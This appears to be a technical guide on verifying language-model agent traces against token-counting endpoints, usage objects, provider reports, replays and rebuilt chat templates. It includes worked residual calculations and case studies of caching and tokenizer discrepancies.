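# Checking agent traces against token counts, provider logs, billing records and replays

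## What an agent trace records and which other records can test it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. Given the task, the model outputs a call to a tool, such as a shell command or a web search. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. The trace is the stored record of such a run, and it normally includes the model calls and tool calls with their inputs, outputs, times and token counts. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and generate, and most providers bill by the token.

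People use traces to debug agents, to study why an agent behaved as it did, and to account for costs. These uses depend on the trace's fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model received and what the agent did. A trace alone gives little sign of its fidelity. If a program drops a call or cuts a long message short, the remaining file still reads like a complete run. Testing a trace therefore means comparing it with other records of the same run, and it helps to know first where in a run the trace can go wrong.

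### One model call, step by step

The harness is the program that builds each prompt, calls the provider, runs the tools and usually writes the trace. The provider is the company or server that runs the model. Some organisations put a gateway between the harness and the provider. The gateway forwards calls and may change, log or bill them.

A call starts when the harness combines the messages so far, the system text (standing instructions) and the definitions of the tools the model may use. The model keeps no memory between calls, as Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code explains, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. These repeated messages and tool results are the resent context. For example, a file that the agent reads after its first call is sent with the second call and every later one.

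The logged prompt is the messages, system text and tool definitions that the trace records as sent in one call. It can be wrong because some harnesses shorten the conversation before sending it but keep the long version on disk. *Session Pruning*, a documentation page for the agent Moltbot, describes a feature that trims old tool results from the context before a model call and leaves the stored transcript unchanged. Claude Code removes a batch of the oldest images and PDFs when a request would exceed a size limit. A reader of the full transcript would think they were still in the model's context.

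A gateway can make similar changes after the request leaves the harness. LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, a guide to running that agent through the LiteLLM gateway, describes a route on which OpenAI compacts the history into a shorter version. The gateway's reply doesn't indicate the compaction, so the harness sends the full history on the next call and OpenAI compacts it again. A trace written by the harness would show the full history on every call.

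The provider may also edit the conversation after the harness sends it. Anthropic's *Context editing* documents an optional feature that clears old tool results on the server once a prompt grows past a threshold, by default 100,000 input tokens. The server replaces the cleared results with placeholder text and, by default, keeps the three most recent tool uses. The harness keeps the unedited history, so a trace that stores only the messages shows a prompt the model never received. The response includes a field that lists the edits, with the number of tool uses and tokens cleared, so a reader can detect the clearing if the trace stores that field.

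Next the provider renders the messages. A model reads one continuous sequence, so the server joins the messages using a chat template, a fixed pattern that marks where each turn begins and who is speaking. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens. The resulting sequence is the rendered prompt, and it usually contains content that the harness never sent. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company places its own hidden system message before everything else. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists request settings that alter the prompt text. Switching on web search or citations changes the system prompt, and the server also writes the model's thinking setting into the prompt.

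The amount of text a token covers varies. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough figure for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Tokenizers differ between models, even those from one company. Anthropic's *Token counting* puts the token count for the same prompt roughly 30 percent higher on its recent Fable and Mythos models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7, so a token count means little without the model's name. Tool definitions also count toward the total. In the page's examples, a greeting with a one-line system prompt comes to 14 tokens, while a one-sentence question about the weather, sent with the definition of a single weather tool, comes to 403.

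The model now writes its answer, but a reasoning model first produces reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills these tokens as output but does not show them as answer text, so a short reply can have a large output count. The response includes a usage object, which gives the token counts for the call. It usually also comes with a request ID, the provider's identifier for that call.

When the model asks for a tool, the harness runs it, and what the trace records about the call depends on the logging code. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code can record a tool's output in the trace, but only for some tools and only when the call succeeds. A call that ends in an error leaves no output record, although a separate event records the failure. If the user refuses a call, there is no result event, and the refusal appears only among the permission decisions.

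Last, the harness writes the trace. Claude Code's trace export is off by default. When turned on, it redacts prompts and tool contents unless an administrator chooses to include them. It also truncates values at 60 KB and marks them as truncated. When a request fails and Claude Code retries it, the optional log of raw requests gets an entry for each attempt, but only a successful attempt leaves a logged response body. The number of logged requests can therefore differ from the number of logged responses even when nothing is wrong.

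### Cached tokens and total input

An agent resends its earlier context with each request, so most of the request is identical to the one before. Providers avoid repeating the computation through prompt caching. They store the intermediate state that the model computed for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. On Claude Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost $4 when the model processes them without storing them, $5 when the server also stores them for five minutes, and $0.20 when it reads them from the cache.

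Because the prices differ, some providers split the input count into uncached input, cache writes and cache reads. The size of the input is then the sum:

total input = uncached input + cache writes + cache reads

Anthropic's field `input_tokens` holds only the uncached part of the input. With a 200,000-token document in the cache and a new question of 50 tokens, the field reads 50. OpenAI uses the same field name for the whole input. In its example the field is 12,000, of which 4,000 tokens were read from the cache, 7,000 were written to it, and the remaining 1,000 were charged at the ordinary price. xAI's *Prompt Caching* likewise shows an input of 125 tokens that includes 98 cached tokens. Anyone who takes Anthropic's field as the whole input undercounts, often by a factor of a hundred or more, and anyone who adds cached tokens to the OpenAI or xAI input total counts them twice.

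Strands Agents' *Usage*, a reference page for an agent toolkit, gives a quick test for whether the input count includes cached tokens. If input plus output equals the stated total, it does; otherwise the cached tokens must be added. The test works for Strands' own records, where the total always includes cached tokens. It fails on the example in DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference*, where 14 prompt tokens and 100 completion tokens equal the stated total of 114, but that total excludes another 1,043 cached tokens. The true input is 1,057 tokens. A reader can detect the error from the figures because an input of 14 tokens cannot include 1,043 cached ones.

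A correctly added token total can still overstate the size of one prompt when a tool runs on the provider's side, because one response may cover several internal model calls. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a web search with 63,000 uncached tokens and 270,000 cache reads. The reads accumulated over the internal calls, and the real context may have been only 63,000 tokens long. Anthropic's own development kit wrongly adds all the counts, including output, to get 334,400 tokens, so it may compact the conversation too early.

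Besides helping to check a bill, cache counts can reveal faults that are hard to see in a trace's text. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how two versions of LiteLLM broke caching in July 2026 for Claude Code sessions running through Amazon's Bedrock service. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of input read from the cache fell from roughly 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and daily spending rose two- to threefold. The fault did not affect the correctness of the answers, so a reader checking only the text of those traces would probably have seen nothing odd.

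### The records available for a check

| Record | Who writes it | Granularity | Content or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage object | Provider; a gateway may rewrite it | One response | Numbers |
| Counting endpoint | Provider, when someone asks | One request | A single number |
| Network capture | A proxy run by the investigator | One request and response | Both |
| Provider request log | Provider | One call, under its request ID | Numbers, sometimes content |
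| Usage report | Provider | Minutes, hours or days | Numbers |
| Invoice | Provider's billing system | Billing period, by line item | Amounts of money |
| Replay | The investigator, by running the agent again | A whole run or part of one | Both, for the new run |

A counting endpoint returns the number of input tokens in a request without running the model. OpenAI's count includes the formatting tokens for message roles and boundaries, which running a tokenizer on the text alone would miss. The residual, the basic quantity in checks on single calls, is the input count that the provider reported minus the endpoint's count for the logged prompt. A small residual is normal. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* called the endpoint's count an estimate and warned that it could include tokens that Anthropic adds and does not bill.

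A network capture is a copy of requests and responses, recorded by a proxy between the harness and the provider. Claude Code can also save raw request bodies that look much the same, but these come from the program under test.

Provider request logs vary in what they keep, but Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a limited check on content that doesn't require access to stored prompts. With Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics*, a developer sends the ID of the previous response with a new request, and the server compares the two requests and reports where they diverged, for instance in the system prompt or the tools. OpenAI's comparable feature returns a reason when it identifies a cache miss. If the trace shows the same tools in both calls but the provider reports that the tools changed, either the trace is wrong or something downstream altered the request.

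Usage reports are much coarser. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* groups usage by minute, hour or day and can split it by API key, workspace or model, but it reports costs only by day. A sample in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* puts 470 requests and 141,201 input tokens into one bucket of about six and a half hours. That averages about 300 input tokens per request, and an error of a few dozen tokens in one request would not be visible in the total. Invoices are coarser still, but the customers who pay them have a reason to complain about errors.

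A replay repeats all or part of the recorded run to look for the divergence, the first point where the new run differs from the recording.

### Agreement and independence

Agreement between two records is evidence only to the extent that the records were produced independently. The provider writes the usage object, the harness copies its numbers into the trace, and a dashboard adds them up, so comparing the dashboard with the trace tests only the addition. Claude Code exports a running token counter and a separate event for each request. If these two agree, the exporter is working properly, but both come from one program, so a call that the program failed to detect is missing from both.

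A number fetched from the provider is better evidence than one logged by the harness, since it never passed through the harness. The usage report includes calls that the harness made but did not log. Anthropic recommends the report for much the same reason, as a source of precise counts that does not rely on the responses alone. The report cannot be used to check the provider's own counting. If the provider's tokenizer miscounts, the usage object and the usage report may well contain the same mistake, and only a count made elsewhere would reveal it.

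LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* shows that the gateway converts other providers' usage objects into OpenAI's format. A trace of calls made through the gateway therefore holds the converted counts, and checking it against the gateway's own spending log would be a weak test.

How independent a record is of the trace also depends on the question. A network capture is good evidence of what the harness sent, because it does not rely on the harness's logging code, but it is weaker evidence of what the model received. When the provider clears old tool results on the server, the capture and the trace agree, but both differ from the rendered prompt the model received.

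### Missing events, wrong content and wrong numbers

A trace can leave out something that happened, often for a mundane reason. For example, Claude Code can get its login for the monitoring system from a small script, and if that script breaks, the monitoring system receives nothing from the session until the script works again. It is also easy to overlook extra calls, such as the separate request Claude Code sends for a summary when it compacts a conversation. That request repeats the whole history being summarized. OpenAI's usage report counts model requests as well as tokens, so comparing it with the trace can reveal that a call is missing, but not which one.

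Wrong content means that the trace includes the event but records the wrong text for it. Examples include truncation, redaction and the edits by harness, gateway or server described above. Token counts can reveal these changes when they alter the number of tokens. Replacing a sentence with another of the same token length leaves the counts unchanged, so detecting it requires a record of the text itself.

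The numbers in a trace can be wrong even when its text is accurate. When a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) finishes, Claude Code writes an event with a field called `total_tokens`, which covers only the subagent's last request. If the subagent made thirty requests, this could be a small fraction of the tokens it used, and Anthropic refers readers to the token counter for real totals. The dollar cost that Claude Code attaches to each request is an estimate.

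A missing call and a count that leaves out cached tokens both lower a run's token total, so a low total alone is not enough to tell them apart. Where request IDs exist, it is usually worth matching the calls one by one before comparing sums.

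## Comparing the logged prompt with the reported input-token count

For a single model call, the most direct numerical test is to subtract the token count of the logged prompt from the reported input count. The difference, called the residual, should be close to zero if the trace holds the whole prompt and nothing changed it on the way to the model. If the harness logged a tool result 3,000 tokens shorter than the version it sent, the residual will be about 3,000.

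### The procedure

For call number n in a conversation:

1. Take the logged prompt: the system text, the tool definitions and every message, in order. Note the model name and the request settings.
2. Submit all of this to the provider's counting endpoint under the same model name. The answer is the counted total, c(n).
3. Add up the input categories in the call's usage object. The sum is the reported total, t(n).
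4. Subtract to get the residual: r(n) = t(n) − c(n).
5. Subtract the residual of the call before: d(n) = r(n) − r(n−1).

Step 3 means adding the categories for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. Google's Gemini models work like OpenAI's, according to skills.sh's *LLM Provider Usage Statistics*. A mistake here can be larger than all other discrepancies combined. In *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, Lemay cites a usage record from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 7 uncached input tokens, 147,695 cache reads and 39,331 cache writes, for a total of 187,033. An investigator who took the 7 for the total would get a residual of about −187,000 even though the trace was good.

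The residual has three parts:

r(n) = u(n) − m(n) + e(n)

Here u(n) is the number of tokens that the model received but the trace lacks, and m(n) is the number that the trace holds but the model never received. e(n) is any difference between how the endpoint and the usage object count the same prompt. The check gives only the net amount, so finding out which term is responsible takes further work.

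The successive differences d(n) help because much of the residual is often constant. A harness that never logs its 2,000-token system text adds 2,000 to every residual in the conversation, and subtracting each residual from the next removes that constant. The differences also show where an error began. Because the harness resends the context with each call, a tool result logged in shortened form raises the residual at the next call and every later one, so the difference is positive at that next call and zero afterwards.

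This comparison works only between consecutive calls in one conversation, with the same model and settings. A subagent has its own history, so its calls need a separate series.

Recounting the logged prompt with Anthropic's token-counting endpoint is free, and even the lowest usage tier allows 5,000 counting requests a minute. The endpoint supports only active models, so it is safer to recount soon after the run, before Anthropic retires the model.

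### The counting endpoints

Anthropic's token-counting endpoint takes the same structured input as a real request, including system text, tools, images and PDFs. Its technical reference, *Count tokens in a Message*, also lists the thinking mode, effort level, tool choice and output format. An investigator should submit these too, because the server writes some settings into the prompt. If the trace didn't store them, their omission can add a small offset to every residual.

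The counting endpoint returns an error for some requests that the model would accept. As of December 2026, Anthropic's endpoint rejects every server tool except the advisor tool. Server tools run on Anthropic's machines and include web search, web fetch, code execution and tool search. The endpoint also rejects the MCP connector, which links the server to outside tools, and any image or document supplied as a URL or a stored file. The technical reference still lists web search and code execution as possible tools, so code written from the reference alone may fail.

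Files are easier to account for than server tools and MCP servers, because the investigator can download a file and submit its contents directly, provided it hasn't changed since the run. For server tools and MCP servers, Anthropic refers developers to the usage object, but that contains the very count being checked. The investigator can instead count the request without the server tool and measure the fixed number of tokens the tool adds with a separate real call. Even then, the reported total can include accumulated cache reads from the provider's internal calls, as in the web search described earlier, so any remaining difference between the expected and reported counts is weak evidence about the trace.

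Anthropic's guide warned in May that the count is an estimate and may include tokens that the company adds, but the December version omits this warning. Such tokens cancel in the residual if they appear in both the count and the usage object, but if they appear in only one, they produce an offset that looks like an error in the trace.

Thinking is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In May, Anthropic stated that thinking from earlier turns didn't count toward the input, but this now depends on the model. According to Anthropic's caching guide, Opus models from 4.5 on, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models keep earlier thinking in context by default. Other models discard it when the user sends a new message. If a trace omits the thinking, its residuals will climb turn by turn on the models that keep it, and fall back at each new user message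 on the models that don't.

OpenAI's token-counting endpoint accepts the same input as the Responses API, which developers use to call its models. Unlike Anthropic's endpoint, it accepts images and files by URL. OpenAI also makes a stronger promise about accuracy than Anthropic does, describing the result as "the exact count the model will receive".

OpenAI's *Get input token counts* lists two parameters, `previous_response_id` and `conversation`, that let a request contain only the newest messages while OpenAI supplies the earlier ones from its own storage. A count made this way measures the stored conversation instead of the trace. To check the trace, the investigator should write out its full history and count that. Comparing the two counts is also useful, because a gap means that the trace and the stored conversation differ in length. The gap can have an innocent cause, since instructions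 don't carry over when a request refers to an earlier response by its ID. If a harness sent them only with the first call, they seem to apply throughout the trace.

OpenAI's documentation is less clear about whether its count includes the hidden system message that the company places before every prompt. The guide to counting doesn't mention this message. In the reference's example, the input "Tell me a joke." comes to 11 tokens. The sentence itself accounts for about five, and the rest are too few for a system message of any length. So either the count excludes the hidden message or the example doesn't reflect a real request.

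Examples in documentation are unreliable for answering such questions. Anthropic's guide includes an example with a thinking block, and the count shown was 88 tokens both for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May and for Claude Opus 5.5 in December. The later model should have produced a higher count, as the next part explains, so Anthropic probably changed the model name without rerunning the example.

Even a real count can differ greatly from the reported figure for identical input. *Token counts mismatch*, a developer's post on Google's forum, reports 261 tokens from Gemini's counting method and 2,324 from the usage data of the actual call. The developer had changed only the method name. No trace was involved, so e(n) accounts for the entire ninefold gap. Anyone who checked a Gemini trace without knowing about this gap would have concluded that most of the prompt was missing from the log.

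### Matching the model version

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, introduced the tokenizer that caused the rise of roughly 30 percent mentioned earlier. Anthropic said at the time that the same input would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. The endpoint uses the tokenizer of the model named in the request. Suppose a harness ran Opus 4.7, but the investigator counts a long prompt under Opus 4.6 and gets 100,000 tokens. The reported total will be around 130,000, and the difference of roughly 30,000 tokens will look like hidden text.

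Multiplying the old count by 1.3 isn't a safe correction, because the ratio varies too much. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the same material under both models:

| Material | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, as text | 5,039 | 7,335 | 1.46 |
| 30-page PDF, mostly text | 56,482 | 60,934 | 1.08 |
| Image, 3456 × 2234 pixels | 1,578 | 4,744 | 3.01 |
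| Image, 682 × 318 pixels | 310 | 314 | 1.01 |

The result for the system prompt falls outside Anthropic's stated range. The threefold rise for the large image comes from Opus 4.7 accepting images at higher resolution, not from text tokenization, and Willison found almost no difference for the small image. An agent that works from screenshots could therefore show a much larger error than one that works from source code.

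Counting each call's tokens with the tokenizer of the exact model that handled it avoids a mismatch, but the trace has to store the model name for every call, not just once for the run. With the wrong tokenizer, the difference between the two counts grows in proportion to the prompt's length, whereas missing system text adds the same amount at every length.

*We built perfect cache. Anthropic broke it from the server* (2026) describes a session of Matrix, an agent program, on April 4, 2026. The input total rose from 220,712 to 284,800 tokens between two consecutive calls, though almost nothing had been added to the conversation. Matrix's developers then built one request from 700 messages and 57 tool definitions and sent it directly to Anthropic from two accounts. The counting endpoint returned 236,678 tokens for both accounts. The usage object also showed 236,678 on one account, but 304,306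 on the other, a residual of 67,628 tokens, or 28.6 percent of the endpoint's count.

Replaying the session from other points gave increases of about the same percentage. This made a new tokenizer more likely than a hidden block of text, but the developers couldn't rule out either. They settled the question twelve days later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Matrix's *We were talking to Opus 4.7 twelve days ago* (2026) reports that they rebuilt the two original requests with the version of their program from April 4 and counted each one under both models:

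| Request of April 4 | Reported then | Counted as Opus 4.6 | Counted as Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 220,712 | 220,712 | 284,471 |
| Nine minutes later | 284,800 | 220,967 | 284,800 |

Each reported total exactly matches the count from one of the tokenizers. Hidden text could hardly have produced exactly 284,800 by accident, so the match is very strong evidence that the later count came from the new tokenizer. Matrix also suspects that Opus 4.7 answered the request, although the response named Opus 4.6. This is plausible. The later call also read nothing from the cache and wrote 284,794 tokens to it, as one would expect if a different model had handled it. But a token count identifies only the tokenizer, and the exact match comes from two calls in a single session.

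An accurate trace can still leave a large residual. In this case, the residual was 64,000 tokens even though the log contained every byte the program had sent. The only possible error in the trace was the model name, which the harness would have copied faithfully from the response. A later section discusses whether providers' own numbers can be trusted.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe four consecutive calls in one conversation, under one model name.

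| Call | Counted c(n) | Reported t(n) | Residual r(n) | Difference d(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,200 | 8,200 | 2,000 | |
| 2 | 7,900 | 9,900 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 9,400 | 14,600 | 5,200 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 21,000 | 9,000 | −12,000 | −17,200 |

The residual in call 1 is 2,000 tokens on a count of 6,200, or 32 percent. A tokenizer mismatch would produce a residual of about that size, so call 1 alone doesn't establish the cause. In call 2, the prompt was 1,700 tokens longer but the residual was still 2,000. A proportional error, such as a tokenizer mismatch, would have raised it to about 2,550. The likely cause is a fixed piece of text that the trace doesn't contain.

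That text could be part of the system prompt or a set of tool definitions, and the harness, the gateway or the provider could have added it. To locate the source, the investigator can send the logged prompt of call 1 straight to the provider, bypassing the harness and the gateway. A low output limit keeps the cost low, and Matrix's test script set it to five tokens. If the provider reports a total of 6,200, the extra text came from the harness or the gateway. If the total is still 8,200, the provider adds the text or counts the prompt differently from its own endpoint. To check whether the text is tool definitions, the investigator can run the harness again with its tools switched off and see whether the residual shrinks.

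At call 3, the residual rises by 3,200 tokens. The obvious explanation is that the agent ran a tool between calls 2 and 3, and the harness sent the full result to the model but logged a shortened version. If the tool read a file and that version of the file still exists, the investigator can count the file's tokens and check whether it is about 3,200 tokens longer than the logged text.

But other causes fit too. The harness may have inserted a reminder, loaded more tool definitions, or logged an image as a bare file name. A change of tokenizer also fits closely. If no result was shortened, the true prompt would be 9,400 plus the 2,000 fixed tokens, or 11,400. Raising that by 28 percent gives 14,592, within ten tokens of the reported 14,600. To check, an investigator can recount the prompt of call 3 under each model that might have served it, as Matrix did, and repeat the call directly to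 see which total the provider reports now.

The residual on a later call would normally help identify the cause as well. It would stay at 5,200 if the cause was a full tool result, which remains in the history, and fall back to 2,000 if it was a reminder that the harness sent only once. If the tokenizer had changed, the residual would keep growing as the conversation got longer.

Call 4 prevents that comparison here because its reported total is lower than call 3's. Conversations normally grow, so the fall from 14,600 to 9,000 tokens would be suspicious even without a recount. The residual of −12,000 suggests that the trace contains history the model didn't receive.

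It also understates how many tokens are missing. If nothing had changed since call 3, the prompt would have contained 26,200 tokens (the 21,000 logged, the 2,000 fixed and the 3,200 from the tool result). The model received 9,000, so 17,200 are missing and d(4) is −17,200. Up to 3,200 of the missing tokens may be the part of the tool result that the trace never recorded.

The harness must have cut some of the newest content. Between calls 3 and 4, the logged prompt grew by 11,600 tokens, which is more than the whole prompt the model received. If the harness had dropped only its oldest messages, it would still have sent all of those new tokens. It may have replaced the whole conversation with a short summary, or dropped the old history and also shortened a large new tool result.

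Before concluding that the prompt was cut, the investigator should look at the raw usage object. If the trace stored only the uncached tokens of call 4, and the missing 17,200 were cache reads and writes, the numbers would be the same even though the model received everything. Faulty fields of this kind are common enough to check for first. In the logs that *Claude Code's JSONL Logs Undercount Tokens by 100x* examines, 75 percent of entries had an input count of 0 or 1. The investigator should also check the request ID, since a total of 9,000 might belong to a subagent's call that someone matched to the wrong entry.

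If the usage figures are sound, the next step is to find out whether the harness or the provider cut the prompt. Some harnesses do this routinely. *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, which is based on Claude's analysis of the program's source code, reports that Claude Code clears old tool results before every call, keeping the latest five and replacing each of the others with a short placeholder. The provider may also have cut the prompt. Anthropic's token-counting endpoint returns the prompt's size before and after clearing if the request includes the context-editing settings, so the investigator can resubmit call 4 to it with the original settings. A count of about 7,000 after clearing, plus the 2,000 fixed tokens, would explain the reported 9,000, though this would require a clearing threshold far below Anthropic's default.

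A real fault of the same type affected Claude Code from March 26 to April 10, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the program was meant to clear old thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep clearing thinking at every turn. Each request carried an instruction for the server to keep only the latest block of thinking, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

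The difference between the recounted and reported totals (the residual) would probably have revealed the cleared thinking sooner. If a trace kept the full thinking and an investigator recounted it without the clearing instruction, the recount would have exceeded the reported total by a growing amount from the moment the user returned. Copying that instruction into the counting request would have left no residual, because the endpoint would have applied the same clearing. It is therefore useful to count twice, once with the original request's settings and once with all editing switched off.

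### Residual patterns and their causes

| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanations | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same positive residual at every call | System text or tool definitions missing from the trace | Text that the provider adds; a setting left out of the count | Send the logged prompt directly; run the harness without tools |
| Residual rises once and stays up | Tool result logged in shortened form, or a message missing | New tool definitions; unlogged image; change of tokenizer | Rerun the tool and count its output; recount under other models |
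| Residual rises for one call and falls back | Reminder that the harness sent only once | Server tool with several internal calls | Look for server-tool use in the response; capture the request |
| Residual grows steadily | Thinking from earlier turns missing from the trace | Wrong tokenizer; a reminder that the harness adds at every turn | Compare the growth with prompt length and with the number of turns |
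| Residual is a fixed percentage of the count | Count made under the wrong model | Provider served a different model from the one it named | Recount under each candidate model |
| Residual drops sharply, often below zero | Harness, gateway or provider cut the history | Cached tokens left out; usage from another call | Add all input categories; match request IDs; count with context editing |
| Same negative residual at every call | Trace holds fixed text that the model didn't receive | Instructions that didn't carry over; count made under a newer tokenizer | Remove the suspected text and count again |

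Two causes often occur together, especially in long runs, and then no row fits exactly. It helps to start at the first call with a nonzero difference and explain each change before moving to the next. In the example, an investigator who started at call 4 would have wrongly concluded that the cut was 12,000 tokens.

### Setting the tolerance with calibration calls

The residual of a faithful trace isn't always zero, so the investigator needs to know how large a normal residual can be. They can measure this with calibration calls, which are real model calls that they write and send without the harness, so they know exactly what each call contains. These calls should use the same account, model and settings as the run, and cover the kinds of material found in it, such as short and long text, tool definitions and images.

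Plotting the residuals of these calls against their counted totals gives roughly a straight line:

r = a + b × c

The constant a is the provider's fixed offset. The slope b should be close to zero, and a slope of around 0.3 means the count used the wrong tokenizer. The scatter around the line sets the tolerance. Suppose twenty calls with text and tools give residuals between 8 and 14 tokens, with no slope. The offset is then about 11, and the investigator can accept any residual within 3 tokens of it, or a little more to be safe. The tolerance for d(n) has to be twice as wide because the two residuals may be off by 3 in opposite directions.

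Matrix's results suggest that the tolerance for text on Anthropic's models can be very small. One account showed no residual on a request of 236,678 tokens, and the rebuilt requests also matched exactly. But the other account was off by 67,628 tokens on the same request. Calibration on one account or in one week therefore doesn't safely carry over to another, and it makes sense to repeat a calibration call periodically during a long run.

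These have to be real calls. Matrix recommends a cheaper method: sending the same text to the counting endpoint at intervals and checking whether the count changes. This would catch a change in the endpoint, but it would have missed the developers' own problem, because on April 4 the endpoint gave the same count for both accounts and only the usage object differed.

The tolerance should be a number of tokens rather than a percentage. On a prompt of 200,000 tokens, a one percent tolerance would allow 2,000 tokens to go missing, or about 1,500 English words. Images should have a separate tolerance because their token count depends heavily on resolution and model.

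The investigator can also test the check itself by taking a trace that passes, deleting a passage of known length from a copy and running the count again. If the check doesn't flag the loss of a 40-token message, a clean result on other traces can't rule out omissions of that size.

### Errors that leave the total unchanged

Even with zero tolerance, this comparison can't detect text that was replaced by other text with the same number of tokens. If a test run ended with "failed" and the trace has "passed", both versions probably have the same token count, so the residual doesn't change. The same goes for a changed digit, a different file name of similar length, or one customer's record in place of another's.

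Additions and removals can cancel. If the harness logs a tool result 3,000 tokens short and drops 3,000 tokens of old history in the same call, u(n) and m(n) are equal and the residual does not change. An exact match is unlikely by chance, but partial cancellation is common, as in call 4. The risk is greatest when the prompt is adjusted to a fixed size, because new text then displaces about the same amount of existing text.

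Reordering the messages also barely changes the total. Only a few tokens at the message boundaries may differ, and this difference can easily fall within the tolerance. But the order can matter a great deal to someone reading the trace, for instance to tell whether the user gave approval before or after the agent deleted a file.

With a tolerance of 50 tokens, the harness could add an instruction of more than 35 words without raising a flag. Even a shorter instruction can measurably affect a model's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added two sentences, 22 words in all, to Claude Code's system prompt to limit the length of the model's messages. In one of the evaluations that Anthropic ran afterwards, scores fell by 3 percent on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the sentences four days later. Differences between successive calls would not reveal an insertion like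 this, because the text is present from the first call of a session and is therefore part of the constant offset that the subtraction removes. Comparing the first call of a session with the first call of a session from the week before, after allowing for any change in the logged text, would give a better chance of finding it.

The check also can't test text that never becomes input. It can test the model's answer at call 3 only at call 4, when the harness sends that answer back as part of the history. The run's final answer has no later call, so an input count can't test it, although it may be the part of the trace that most people read. The check also misses any separate call that the harness failed to log, such as one made by a subagent, because there is no logged prompt to count and therefore no residual.

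## Rebuilding the prompt from its template

Replacing a passage with another of the same token length doesn't change the token count, but comparing the tokens themselves can reveal the change. Open-weight models make this comparison possible because their developers publish the chat template and tokenizer along with the weights. Anyone can use these to rebuild the rendered prompt from the logged messages and check it against the one the server used.

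### Comparing token IDs

Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, its token ID, and the model receives the prompt as a list of these IDs. Many servers return only text and token counts, but vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, can also return the IDs. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a request can set `return_token_ids` to true since version 0.10.2. The response then includes `prompt_token_ids`, the prompt's IDs after the server has applied the chat template, and `token_ids`, the IDs that the model generated.

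The IDs arrive with the response, so the harness has to request and store them during the run. Strands Agents' *vLLM* documents an extension that captures both lists and writes them into the trace. For a call with stored IDs, the check has five steps:

1. Load the template and tokenizer in the versions that the server used.
2. Render the logged messages and tool definitions with the original settings.
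3. Tokenize the result.
4. Compare it with `prompt_token_ids` and find the first position where the two lists differ.
5. Decode a few dozen tokens around that position in both lists and read the text.

The model's name isn't enough for step 1, because developers sometimes correct a template after release. Moonshot AI did so for its Kimi K2 models, and only the commit hash (the identifier of one saved version) distinguishes the old template from the new. The operator may also have replaced the template. vLLM's *Online Serving* describes a start-up option, `--chat-template`, that loads a template from a separate file, and an endpoint, `/tokenizer_info`, that returns the template in use. Saving that endpoint's response at the start of a run provides a record of the template.

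The `apply_chat_template` function in Hugging Face's Transformers library can handle steps 2 and 3. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two settings that can produce a false mismatch. The first, `add_generation_prompt`, adds the marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the rebuilt prompt usually ends a few tokens early. The second matters when the investigator renders the prompt to text and tokenizes it separately, because some tokenizers then add a start token even though the template already includes one. The extra token shifts every later token by one place, so a comparison by position would find differences almost everywhere. Letting the function do the tokenizing avoids this.

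vLLM's own render endpoint also turns a chat request into token IDs without running the model. According to vLLM's *Renderer APIs*, this step doesn't need a GPU, so checking a long trace is cheap. But the endpoint uses the server's rendering code, and a bug there would affect both lists equally. Transformers is the more independent check. If the endpoint reproduces the reported IDs and Transformers doesn't, the log is probably complete and the server handles the template differently. If neither reproduces them, the fault more likely lies in the log, the template version or the settings.

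### Correct messages and a different prompt

Suppose a trace contains these messages for an agent's second model call. The example is invented, but the template behaviour is real.

| Logged content | Role | In the rendered prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "Find out why the build fails." | User | Yes |
| "The config file may be out of date. I'll read it before I touch the code." | Assistant, reasoning | No |
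| `cat build.cfg` | Assistant, command | Yes |
| The contents of `build.cfg` | User | Yes |

The harness sent all four items and logged them correctly. But LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any assistant reasoning that comes before the last user message. Some harnesses, such as Terminus-2, return terminal output as a user message, so the template drops the reasoning that came before it. If the harness had returned the output under the tool role, the template would have kept the reasoning.

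The token counts match in this case because the investigator's copy of the template drops the same text. The rebuilt prompt is still worth reading, because someone who had only the messages might attribute the agent's next command to a plan that was no longer in the prompt.

Templates can also change the text of tool calls. In an example from LMSYS, the model writes a tool call as compact JSON, and the server parses it into a structured field. On the next request, the template writes that field out with its own spacing, so `{"path":"build.cfg"}` becomes `{"path": "build.cfg"}`, which has the same meaning but different tokens.

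Tool definitions have a similar problem. According to Hugging Face's *Tool use*, Transformers accepts either a finished JSON schema or a Python function, from which it generates a schema using the argument types and the function's written description. If a developer has reworded that description since the run, the rebuilt definition won't match, even if the tool's name and behavior are unchanged. The trace should therefore store the schema that the harness sent. The investigator may also have to convert logged tool calls, because OpenAI's format stores the arguments as a JSON string and Transformers expects a dictionary.

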